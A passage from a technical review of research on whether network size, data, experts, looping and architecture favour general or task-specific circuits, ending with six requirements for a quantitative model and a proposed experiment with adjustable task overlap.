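Mutual benefit may depend more on having the right data than on model size. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) kept the model fixed and varied how many training examples included both an image and a sound. In one task, the model had to add a digit in an image to a spoken digit and give the last digit of the sum, so it needed both inputs. Loss on this task stayed at chance until the model had seen about 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs counting repeats. Adding unpaired images or recordings didn't help. When all the pairs came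 at the start of training, the model learned the task and then forgot it. Ma and Narayanan note that the 2023 barrier exists because the older formula treats the benefit as a constant. Their results suggest that the benefit has to be learned, and that a larger model may gain nothing from a mixture with too few pairs.

Different kinds of text can also help or hinder one another. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimated how each kind affects performance on three tests. Mathematical text had a larger positive effect on a programming test than code did (1.34 versus 0.47), while books had a negative effect on all three tests. The benefit from mathematics might come from a reasoning circuit that mathematics and programming share, but a statistical fit can't identify such a circuit.

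### Narrow skills that need broad training

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a case in which trying to save resources by training a model only on the one skill it needs fails completely. They extended the parity tasks that Michaud and other colleagues had used to test the quantization model. Each of four simple tasks depended on four particular bits out of 64, and a combined task depended on all 16 of those bits.

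Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of the simple tasks and the combined one, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, usually in the first 200 million. Only a fifth of their examples came from that task. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within 2 billion examples.

The likely reason is that the simple tasks break the combined task into manageable steps. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that can already compute the four simple answers only has to combine them. Parity is hard to learn because getting some of the bits right gives little indication of which others matter, even though training doesn't test the choices one by one. This is the same obstacle as in the low-hanging-fruit argument, where a large circuit does nothing until it is complete. Broad training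 helps by providing useful pieces along the way.

Expressivity mattered too. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned the combined task in only 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly. A further check suggested that having fewer parameters was probably not the only reason. With two layers, a network can work out the simple answers in the first and combine them in the second. This doesn't explain why networks with one layer also did better with broad training than without it.

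Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived, and point out that many narrow systems work well without broad training. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to learn from a large collection of text. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for finding a narrow circuit, but the finished circuit may not be general, since its parts might be useful only for these five tasks.

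### Taking a narrow network out of a broad one

If a broad model kept each skill in its own set of neurons, a developer could train it on everything and then delete what they didn't need. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks. They removed the neurons that mattered least to one combined task, stopping when a little more training could no longer restore it. Often the network could still recover some of the other combined task, so the two tasks shared neurons. The overlap varied a good deal with the random starting weights.

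Extra training on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, separated the tasks better. The researchers could then remove more neurons without losing the wanted task, and the unwanted one didn't come back.

They also tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, into a smaller model for Python code. Removing neurons and then retraining on Python worked better than training a small model from scratch, with or without a larger model as its teacher. This comparison treats the general model as already available and doesn't count the compute used to train it. After retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed to matter least for Python, so the method apparently failed to find a separate set of Python neurons, if one exists.

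This could mean that the model's Python ability relies on general circuits, but specialised circuits would produce the same result if each were spread over many neurons. Retraining may also rebuild whatever the deletions damaged. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a better method might separate the skills more cleanly. They also acknowledge that they didn't test how well the smaller language models performed outside Python.

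They connect the difficulty to whether models rely on general or specialised circuits. If a model's abilities come from many task-specific circuits, it should be possible in principle to transfer a few of them to a small model. If they come from one unified algorithm, a narrow model may have trouble matching a general one even on its own subject.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

Some people take models' improvement on many tests at once as evidence for a unified ability. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examines this by applying principal component analysis to the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks. Each component in this analysis is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores.

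The largest component accounted for about half the variation, and it gave similar positive weights to tests of science, programming, mathematics and other subjects. A model that was good at one subject therefore tended to be good at the others. A much weaker second component distinguished models good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models from that period scored highest on this component, which explains the paper's title. The remaining components were no larger than random data would produce.

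These results are good evidence of a common factor in scores, though they may overstate its size. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the tests look more closely related than they are. The data also combine older and newer models, so general progress contributes to the correlation.

The common factor is weak evidence about circuits, though, because it could appear even if ten tests each depended on a separate circuit. If a developer added data for all ten subjects to each new model, the first model might score 20% on every test, the next 50% and the one after that 80%. The scores would be perfectly correlated, and one component would explain all the variation. Increasing network size could have the same effect without the added data. In the quantization model, every skill is independent, but larger networks learn more of them, so scores on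 many tests rise together.

The analysis could also miss a general circuit that exists. If every model had the same general circuit and it worked equally well in all of them, it would contribute to every score but to none of the differences between models.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Both would produce similar scores. The post's author thinks the second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but that training could also improve unrelated skills.

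The post suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not trained on and checking whether the scores follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks count as unusual. A developer could run a more direct experiment by training copies of one model on different narrow subjects and measuring which other scores change. Even then, if training on mathematics improved programming scores, that would only show that something transfers. To show that both subjects use the same circuit, researchers would have to disable it and check whether both scores fall.

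## Adding memory compared with adding computation

Most of the networks described so far became more expressive by getting wider, which adds both weights that can store information and computation on every input. Extra storage and extra computation might favour different circuits, because storing answers mainly requires space, while running a general procedure also requires enough steps. Two newer designs let researchers add storage and computation separately.

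### Networks with many experts

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token goes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts network has several MLPs per layer, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. A layer that has 64 experts and uses two per token stores the weights of 64 MLPs but does little more computation than a layer with only two. Researchers therefore count total parameters, which measure storage, separately from active parameters, which measure computation per token.

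*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) examines what the extra storage is good for. It first proves a limit for one-layer networks on the task of deciding whether two points in a graph share a neighbour. Attention has to gather the relevant connections into a single vector before any expert can use them, and the length of that vector is the network's width. If the vector is too short, no number of experts can make up for the missing information.

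A dense network can solve the task if its width equals the number of points in the graph. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a mixture of $K$ experts with the same total number of parameters has to be narrower by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. With 64 experts, it is one eighth as wide. With enough experts, the mixture is too narrow to solve a problem that the dense network can solve.

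Memorising, by contrast, takes fewer active parameters in a mixture of experts than in a dense network. To store arbitrary yes-or-no labels for $n$ random inputs, a dense network needs about $n$ parameters, all of them active. A mixture of width $m$ needs about as many in total, but with $\sqrt{n/m}$ experts, only about $\sqrt{nm}$ are active. For a million inputs and a width of 100, that means 100 experts and roughly 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

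Trained networks behaved much the same way. Jelassi and colleagues made phone books of random names and numbers, and found that the size of the largest phone book a network could memorise depended on its total parameters. A mixture with 42 million active parameters memorised more than a dense network with ten times as many. In finding the shortest path through new graphs of 50 points, accuracy depended mostly on active parameters, and adding experts improved it little.

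They then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens. Mixtures roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on commonsense and mathematics tests. The mixtures also had a larger gap between their accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data and on similar new ones, which suggests that they relied more on memorising.

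Comparing models with equal total parameters puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because they do much less computation per token. When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models that predicted text equally well, the mixtures were better at world knowledge and about equal at reasoning.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds a similar limit using statistics. In the worst case it analyses, a mixture behaves like a dense model with the same number of active parameters, and the number of experts has only a logarithmic effect. The paper notes that experts could do better than this if they specialise in a way that suits the data.

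### The best number of experts for reasoning

More recent work suggests that the effect of experts on reasoning depends on the amount of data. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, loss on ordinary text kept falling. Accuracy kept rising on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose until the model had about 6 billion total parameters, or about 20 training tokens per parameter, and then fell.

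Models that activated a smaller fraction of their experts did better on every test when computation per token was low. When it was higher, the best models for mathematics and programming activated a larger fraction. Neither reinforcement learning on mathematics problems nor a majority vote over 128 answers removed the decline on GSM8K.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that adding experts leaves each one with too little data. If a token uses two experts out of eight, each expert is trained on about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens. If it uses two out of 256, each is trained on about 1 billion. This resembles modular addition, where networks memorise the answers when the dataset is small and learn the rule when it is large. But Nakamura and colleagues measured accuracy, so their experiments don't show that the models replaced a rule with stored answers.

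In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) found instead that adding experts improved reasoning at all three model sizes they tested. With the same training computation, mixtures with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least eight experts beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters on reasoning and on the average of 14 tests.

The two results may be compatible. The smallest mixture that beat the dense model had 1.3 billion parameters in total, and its computing budget was enough to train it on roughly 280 billion tokens. That is more than 200 tokens per total parameter (calculated from the reported sizes), far above the 20 at which Nakamura and colleagues saw reasoning peak. Chen and colleagues also tested at most 16 experts for each active one, compared with 128 in the sparsest models of the earlier study.

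*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compares mixture-of-experts models with dense models that have equal total parameters, training computation and data. At both 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, the mixtures did best with about 20% of their parameters active, and at that level they beat the dense models. The mixtures had to process more tokens to use the same computation, so Li and colleagues repeated some of the data. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures overfit more to repeated data. Li and colleagues chose the 20% figure by how well the models predicted text, and it may not be best for reasoning.

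Loss is a poor guide here. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that using a smaller fraction of the parameters lowers the best achievable loss at all five computing budgets it examines. But Nakamura and colleagues' models got worse at mathematics while their loss kept improving.

### Using the same layers several times

A looped transformer adds computation without storage by passing each token through the same block of layers several times. Chen and colleagues estimated how much this helps by working out the effective size of a looped model:

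$$N_{\text{eff}} = N + \kappa_1 N_{\text{loop}}\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/\kappa_2}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters, $N_{\text{loop}}$ is the number in the repeated block, and $R$ is the number of passes. The constant $\kappa_1$ sets the most that looping can add, and $\kappa_2$ sets how quickly the benefit levels off. With invented values of $\kappa_1 = 1.5$ and $\kappa_2 = 2$, a second pass would be worth 0.59 extra blocks, four passes would be worth 1.17, and the total could never exceed 1.5.

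In the fitted formula, this limit is higher for models with more experts. The router can send a token to different experts on each pass, so the extra computation makes use of the extra storage. Adding memory and adding computation can therefore complement each other.

Looping helped most with reasoning. In their largest test, Chen and colleagues compared a looped mixture with an ordinary one more than twice its size, training both with about the same amount of computation. The table shows scores when the looped model makes four passes, which takes 1.5 times the larger model's computation per token.

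| Test | Larger model, 2.9 billion parameters | Looped model, 1.3 billion parameters | Looped score divided by larger model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 29.8 | 31.5 | 1.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42.9 | 41.5 | 0.97 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 46.9 | 42.2 | 0.90 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 13.8 | 9.8 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 39.8 | 27.1 | 0.68 |

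Extra computation made up for the missing parameters on the reasoning tests but not on the factual ones. However, the larger model had trained on about 6 trillion tokens, compared with 3 trillion for the looped one. Some of its advantage on the factual tests may therefore come from the extra facts in its training data rather than from having more parameters to store them.

Looping also makes a network reuse its weights, because the same block has to be useful on every pass. The result is a kind of procedure shared between the steps of one computation, but the block could still contain separate circuits for separate tasks.

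### Problems an architecture can solve

Changing a network's operations can matter more than repeating them. *Olmo Hybrid* compares architectures by the problems they can solve on inputs of any length. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, but its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. A linear recurrent network reads the tokens in order and updates a memory of fixed size. A hybrid contains both transformer layers and linear recurrent layers.

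State tracking means following something through a series of changes. In the shell game, a ball is under one of five cups, and the player has to follow every swap to know where it ends up. Recall means retrieving something from earlier in the input, such as the 36th entry in a list. State-based recall combines the two. For example, a program might swap the values of several variables and then use one of them to choose an entry from a list.

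| Problem, for inputs of any length | Transformer | Linear recurrent network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | No | Yes, in some designs | Yes |
| Recall | Yes | No | Yes |
| State-based recall | No | No | Yes |

The negative results for transformers depend on two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, being different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The recurrent network fails at recall because a fixed-size memory can't hold an arbitrarily long list. A network that fails on long inputs may still handle short ones.

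The recurrent layers in the hybrid are of a type called Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies its memory by a matrix at each token. With $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, that matrix can be

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps two stored values. Without the factor of 2, it would replace both values with their average, and the network could no longer tell them apart. The factor gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue, which is why the paper calls this feature "negative eigenvalues".

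*Olmo Hybrid* proves that a hybrid can solve state-based recall with a single switch from recurrent layers to attention. The recurrent layers compute which position to look up, and attention retrieves the entry. The paper also proves that hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹ if the input includes enough blank tokens as working space. One such problem is evaluating a logical formula of any length.

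These proofs show that suitable weights exist, and small experiments tested whether training could find them. Hybrids scored almost perfectly on all three problems. Transformers quickly got worse at state tracking as the number of swaps grew, and recurrent networks got worse at recall as the list grew. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest state-based recall problems fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

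The researchers then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of similar size. The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same accuracy on MMLU. After the first stage of training, it was better at mathematics (27.0 versus 23.3) but worse at programming (17.1 versus 19.6), even though the paper's examples of state tracking come from programming. After a further stage, the hybrid was ahead in both.

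The two training runs differed slightly, so the researchers also trained models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters under matched conditions. They fitted the usual scaling law, in which the data term is $B/D^\beta$ and $D$ is the number of training tokens. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for hybrids and 94.9 for transformers. Because the exponent is small, this 12% difference means a hybrid needs about 44% fewer tokens to reach the same data term. The fits also predict that with large amounts of data the transformer needs fewer parameters for a given loss, so the hybrid's advantage is mainly that it needs less data.

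### From expressive power to better scaling

It isn't obvious why an architecture that can follow swaps should need less text to do well on exam questions. *Olmo Hybrid* offers an explanation based on the quantization model, in which a language model learns many separate tasks in order of usefulness. If the architecture can express a task, a small circuit solves it for all inputs. If not, the model can only approximate the task with a large lookup table that covers common inputs. Let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of tasks that the architecture can't express, $C$ the parameters for a small circuit and $C'$ the parameters for a table. The average number of parameters per task is then

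$$C + \epsilon(C'-C)$$

Suppose a circuit takes 10 parameters and a table takes 100. If the architecture can't express 20% of the tasks and needs tables for them, the average task takes 28 parameters. If a new operation reduces this 20% to 10%, the average falls to 19, and a network of the same size can learn about 47% more tasks. Some of the extra tasks may be ones that the old architecture could express but had no room for. Tables' share of the network also falls, from 71% to 53%, so greater expressivity favours general circuits in this example.

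The steps of the argument have different kinds of support:

- Hybrids can express some tasks that transformers can't. The paper proves this, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.
- Ordinary text contains enough of these tasks to matter. This is an assumption, which the paper makes plausible with examples from code.
- Tasks that a model can't express take more parameters or examples to learn, or leave a higher loss. This is also an assumption.
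- If so, greater expressivity lowers the loss at every model size and amount of data. The paper proves this inside the quantization model.
- Hybrids need less data than transformers to reach the same loss. The researchers measured this.
- Greater expressivity causes the saving. This is a conjecture.

The measurements give least support to the part about circuit size. Hybrids had a clear advantage in data but not in parameters or in the lowest loss they could reach. The researchers conclude that the results best fit a version of the model in which inexpressible tasks need more examples but no more parameters. In that version, a lookup table takes up no more room than a general circuit, so the saving in the example above disappears.

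A more serious problem is that negative eigenvalues made almost no difference to language modelling. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids scored 0.669 with them and 0.667 without them on a measure of prediction error, though removing them had ruined state tracking in the small experiments. Hybrids built with Mamba2, a less expressive recurrent layer, did worse (0.698), as the theory predicts, but Mamba2 also differs in other ways. The researchers suggest that Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues may still be more expressive than a transformer, or that hybrids benefit from something else, such as more stable training.

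### Opposite effects on general circuits

Overall, extra storage helped most with facts, and extra passes through the same layers helped most with reasoning. Facts mostly need specialised circuits, whereas a procedure that works on new problems is general. Adding storage may therefore favour specialised circuits, while adding serial computation may favour general ones. Most larger models gain both at once, so they could move in either direction. This would help explain why studies that measure expressivity only by parameter count disagree.

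The evidence for this is limited, and some of it suggests the opposite. Experts improved reasoning when the models had plenty of data. The hybrid's largest saving in data was on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge. After preliminary training as an assistant, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (73.6 versus 69.1) but much lower on BBH (57.3 versus 69.3). The training recipe was developed for Olmo 3 and may not have suited the hybrid.

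Separate experts are not necessarily specialised circuits. All tokens share the same attention layers, and one expert may do work that many tasks need. Li and colleagues included a shared expert that processes every token and is as large as the chosen experts combined. Two experts could also contain copies of the same procedure. The number of experts is therefore a poor measure of how many different circuits a network has.

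Reasoning tests don't measure general circuits either. A model could solve many school mathematics problems with a large collection of templates, and a model that answers trivia questions may use one general circuit to look up all its facts. Researchers also disagree about which tests measure reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues counted HellaSwag as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues counted it as a memorisation test.

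## What a quantitative model would have to show

To settle the question, a model would have to predict how the relative efficiency of general circuits changes as a network becomes more expressive. Write this ratio as $R(E)$, where $E$ is a named measure of expressivity such as width. The model should give the sign of

$$\frac{d \ln R}{d \ln E}$$

and any crossover point, where $\ln R$ passes through zero. A positive sign means that general circuits gain on specialised ones as networks grow, and a negative sign means that they lose ground. The logarithm treats the two kinds of circuit evenly, because doubling the efficiency of one moves $\ln R$ as far as doubling the efficiency of the other moves it back.

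The model has to give both the slope of $R$ and the crossover. If $R$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, general circuits have become more favourable but are still less favourable than specialised ones.

### What happens to the data as the network grows

The sign can depend on how the training data changes with the size of the network. If $D$ is the amount of data, then

$$\frac{d \ln R}{d \ln E} = \frac{\partial \ln R}{\partial \ln E} + \frac{\partial \ln R}{\partial \ln D}\cdot\frac{d \ln D}{d \ln E}$$

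The first term is the effect of network size with the data held fixed. The second is the effect of more data, multiplied by how fast the data grows with network size.

Suppose that the two partial derivatives are $-0.2$ for size and $0.5$ for data. These numbers are invented, though $0.5$ is also the value in the grokking example where $R$ was proportional to $\sqrt{D}$. If a network with $R = 1$ is made ten times as large and trained on the same dataset, $R$ falls to 0.63. If the dataset also grows tenfold, $R$ rises to 2.0. The two effects cancel when the dataset grows by a factor of about 2.5. A fixed dataset isolates the effect of size, while a growing one is closer to how developers train larger models, so researchers have to state which they used.

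"More data" can also mean either more examples of the same tasks or examples of new tasks, and a rule for the data has to specify which. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to training that repeats the same text. Repetition doesn't create new rare skills, so the number of skills a network learns depends on both its parameters and the amount of unique text. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that vision models' success on new combinations of familiar concepts depended on the diversity of the data, not just its amount. In the 100-task illustration, whether growth added examples or tasks decided whether the general circuit kept its lead.

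Some data requirements may not depend on the network. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) measured how many examples three language models needed to generalise on tasks that chain two or three steps. The number rose as a power of the vocabulary size, with exponents between 2.1 and 2.6 and no consistent trend from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. If the task alone sets the requirement, a larger network can't make up for too small a dataset. But if the dataset grows with the network, it would eventually be large enough, and the improvement would look like an effect of network size. Similar exponents don't rule out a real effect of size, though, since a larger model could need, say, half as many examples at every vocabulary size.

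### Six requirements

Both kinds of solution have to fit in the networks under comparison. Otherwise the result shows only which solution is possible, not which is the better trade-off. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), for example, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks failed on the longer numbers however wide they were, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Comparing widths at that depth would not show whether width favours general circuits.

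The amount of structure that tasks share has to be a variable. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quantization model leaves such structure largely unexplored. To see how much this matters, suppose that a fraction $s$ of the machinery for each of $M$ tasks is common to all of them. Separate circuits need $M$ units of capacity and a shared design needs $s + M(1-s)$, so

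$$R = \frac{M}{s + M(1-s)}$$

With ten tasks, $R$ is 1 if they share nothing, 1.8 if they share half and 5.3 if they share 90%, so choosing $s$ in advance determines much of the model's result. *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi--Task Learning* (2026) describes one way to build partly shared tasks, in which a vector common to all tasks and a vector specific to each one determine the correct outputs.

Storage and computation have to vary separately, because a single measure of size could average two opposite effects and report no effect.

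The model has to account for which circuits training finds as well as which are most efficient, because a very efficient circuit makes no difference if training never reaches it. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for in-context regression includes the amount of training for this reason, and its crossover point moves as training continues.

The model must also predict results for network sizes left out of the fit, because a formula with a separate constant for each width can match almost any trend. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, judge their formula by how well it extrapolates when parameters, data and training steps all vary together, and report that it extrapolates considerably better than earlier formulas. Their formula meets this requirement for performance, but it does not describe circuits.

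The measure of generality has to be independent of the result it is meant to explain. If researchers call a circuit general because the network did well on new inputs, they can't cite that performance as evidence that general circuits caused it. The measure also has to work equally well at every model size. Overlap between circuits fails this test because it can fall in larger models even when the circuits perform the same function.

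### Solvable models in which tasks share components

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues set a useful standard for prediction in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). They studied the parity tasks from the work on the quantization model. Their model gives each skill a predefined function that is zero on every other task, and training only sets how strongly each function contributes. They calibrated the model on a network that learned one skill, then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills as training time, data or width varied. The calibration implied that the network needed about 800 examples and four neurons per skill.

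The model's predictions were good, though some networks used their neurons for a rarer skill before a more common one. But in the model, no two skills apply to the same input or share a component, so a general circuit would have no function.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, made sharing a variable. Their network receives $M$ types of input and produces $M$ types of output, and each of the $M^2$ pairings is a task. It can send each task through its own hidden pathway or send many tasks through the same one. If $P$ tasks share a pathway, the strength $B_2$ of its hidden weights changes according to

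$$\tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\left(S - B_2B_1^2D\right)$$

where $B_1$ is the strength of the input and output weights, $S$ and $D$ here describe correlations in the data, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The equation for $B_1$ is similar but contains $\sqrt{P}$ instead of $P$. With ten types of input and ten of output, the factor $P/M^2$ is 100 times as large for a pathway that all the tasks share as for a private one. In a network with both, the shared pathway removes most of the loss before the private ones have learned much. This is a precise version of Pope's argument that circuits grow faster when more examples reinforce them.

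The networks handled new pairings reliably once they had trained on about 40% of the pairings, but only if their initial weights were small. Networks with large initial weights fitted the training tasks equally well but failed on new pairings. Saxe and colleagues saw the same pattern with rotated and rearranged images.

They fixed in advance which pathways each input could use, whereas an ordinary network has to learn this. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyses networks that learn it, and concludes that they always learn a common pathway faster than one that covers only some of the inputs or outputs. Its networks then learned pathways that served two contexts, while pathways for a single context stayed inactive.

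These results are good evidence that training can favour sharing, but they don't show how that preference changes with size. The solution of Saxe and colleagues doesn't depend on the number of hidden neurons, so width has no effect as long as the starting weights are small. If the starting weights are large, a sufficiently wide network barely changes its internal features during training. An experiment that widens a network therefore also needs a rule for setting the network's starting weights.

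The closest existing result to a formula for $R(E)$ is in *The Information-Theoretic Benefit of Shared Representations under Orthogonality Constraints* (Dittrich, Potocki and Grohs, 2026). In its model, all $M$ tasks depend on one complicated function, and each task applies its own simple step to that function's value. The paper compares a joint description of the tasks, which stores the complicated function once, with separate descriptions, which have to store it $M$ times. Both use a total of $n$ bits.

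The function is a sum of patterns at finer and finer scales. Each scale takes twice as many bits to describe as the one before and contributes half as much, so doubling the bits roughly halves the error. With ten tasks, each separate description has only a tenth of the bits and is much less accurate. Dittrich and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\text{error of the best separate descriptions}}{\text{error of the best joint description}} \ge \frac{M}{4}\cdot\frac{1+1/n}{1+2M^2/n}$$

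For ten tasks, the formula gives these values at four of the budgets where it holds for every set of tasks in the model:

| Budget (bits) | Guaranteed error ratio |
|---|---|
| 160 | 1.12 |
| 480 | 1.77 |
| 1,120 | 2.12 |
| 10,080 | 2.45 |

The guaranteed error ratio approaches 2.5. Since doubling the bits roughly halves the error, this means separate descriptions need about 2.5 times as many bits for the same accuracy. That ratio of bits is close to the definition of $R$. If bits stand for a network's capacity, the formula seems to imply that $R$ rises with expressivity and then levels off.

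However, the formula gives only a minimum for the advantage. The true advantage at small budgets could be much larger, so the ratio might not rise at all. The model also rules out a crossover in favour of separate descriptions, because a set of separate descriptions already counts as a joint description. Every task depends completely on the same function, so the degree of sharing never varies. Dittrich and colleagues also prove a similar advantage for a neural network with a shared trunk, but they construct its weights by hand instead of training it.

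Their tasks are also useful because the outputs are orthogonal (roughly, uncorrelated) even though the tasks share their entire difficult part. A researcher who compared only the outputs would see no sign of the sharing.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, combine a proof with experiments on size. They build each task by choosing a few modules from a larger set, and they prove that an ordinary network can approximate all such tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 therefore roughly doubles the part of the general solution that grows. If each task uses three modules, the same change increases the number of combinations a memorising network must store about ninefold, from 560 to 4,960.

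In experiments by Redhardt and colleagues, larger networks did better on unseen combinations, provided they trained on enough different tasks. This is strong evidence that added expressivity can help general circuits even when it also makes memorising easier. Performance dropped when a module was missing from the training tasks, or when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. Redhardt and colleagues leave open when gradient descent is guaranteed to find the general solution. They also cite studies in which large models did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and the gap did not narrow as the models grew.

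### How the models score

The table scores these models and several earlier ones against the six requirements. The scores are judgements, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Model | Both solutions fit | Sharing varies | Storage and computation separate | Covers training | Predicts new sizes | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
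| Varma and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Quantization model | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Huang and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nam and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saxe and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dittrich and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
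| Redhardt and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

The quantization model and the models of Huang and colleagues and Nam and colleagues score "no" for fit because the tasks within each model share nothing. This simplification also makes it easy to predict what a network of a new size will learn. Saxe and colleagues include sharing, but their solution doesn't include network size. The shared-feature extension of Huang and colleagues' model partly combines sharing and size, but it only determines which features the best network contains, not which ones training finds.

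A better model could start from the tasks of Dittrich and colleagues, give each task a part that no other task shares, and add learning dynamics like those of Saxe and colleagues. It would still need separate terms for storage and computation, which none of the models has.

### An experiment with adjustable overlap

The experiment proposed below doesn't appear in any of these papers. It adapts Redhardt and colleagues' modular tasks and the deletion tests that Michaud and colleagues used on networks trained on parity tasks.

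Each task combines four modules, and the network receives a label identifying them. Some come from a common pool of 16, and the rest belong to that task only. The overlap is the fraction of a task's modules that comes from the pool, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Because every task has four modules, changing the overlap changes how much tasks can share while keeping the circuitry needed for a single task about the same. With 200 tasks, separate circuits need 800 module copies at any overlap. A fully shared design needs 416 at an overlap of 0.5 and only 16 at an overlap of 1.

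The networks have seven widths, doubling from 64 to 4,096 neurons per layer. At each width there are five designs:

- networks with two, four or eight layers;
- two-layer networks that run the same layers two or four times.

A four-layer network and a two-layer network that runs its layers twice do about the same amount of computation, but the first has roughly twice as many weights to store information in. Comparing two-layer networks that run their layers once, twice and four times shows the effect of computation with storage held fixed.

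The whole experiment is repeated under each of three data rules. The first keeps the tasks and examples fixed. The second adds examples of the same 200 tasks in proportion to the number of parameters. The third adds tasks in proportion to width, from 25 at the smallest width to 1,600 at the largest. At full overlap there are 1,820 possible tasks, so at least 220 remain for testing. In every case, the pool modules appear about equally often in training, and each is combined with many others. All networks start with small weights, scaled by the same rule at every width.

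With 20 random starts per condition, this comes to 10,500 small networks. So many are necessary because, at some sizes, Zhao and colleagues' networks either learned to generalise or failed, with few results in between. The average over all runs could fall with size while the average of the successful runs kept rising. The analysis should therefore report the success rate separately from what the successful networks learned. With 20 runs, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points in either direction. Using 100 runs near a crossover point would reduce this to about 10.

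Measuring $R$ requires two more kinds of network at each size. In the shared design, all tasks that use a pool module must use the same block of neurons for it. In the separate design, each task has its own block. The researchers train both to the same target loss, then remove as many parameters as they can without exceeding that loss. $R$ is the number of parameters left in the separate design divided by the number left in the shared one. They can repeat the calculation using parameter norm instead of parameter count. Only sizes at which both designs reach the target loss count towards the slope.

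The ordinary networks show what training finds when nothing forces it to share. Researchers disable each neuron in turn and record the added loss $h_k$ on each task $k$, counting any improvement as zero. The effective number of tasks that depend on the neuron is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k h_k\right)^2}{\sum_k h_k^2}$$

This number equals 1 if all the damage falls on one task and 20 if it falls equally on 20 tasks. A high number isn't enough to show that the tasks share a procedure, but the researchers know which tasks use each module, so they can check whether the damage falls on those tasks and no others.

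A second test detects different neurons that do the same work. It keeps only the neurons that matter for one task and checks whether they can also carry out that task's pool modules in other tasks. The two forced designs check both tests, which should find almost complete sharing in one design and almost none in the other.

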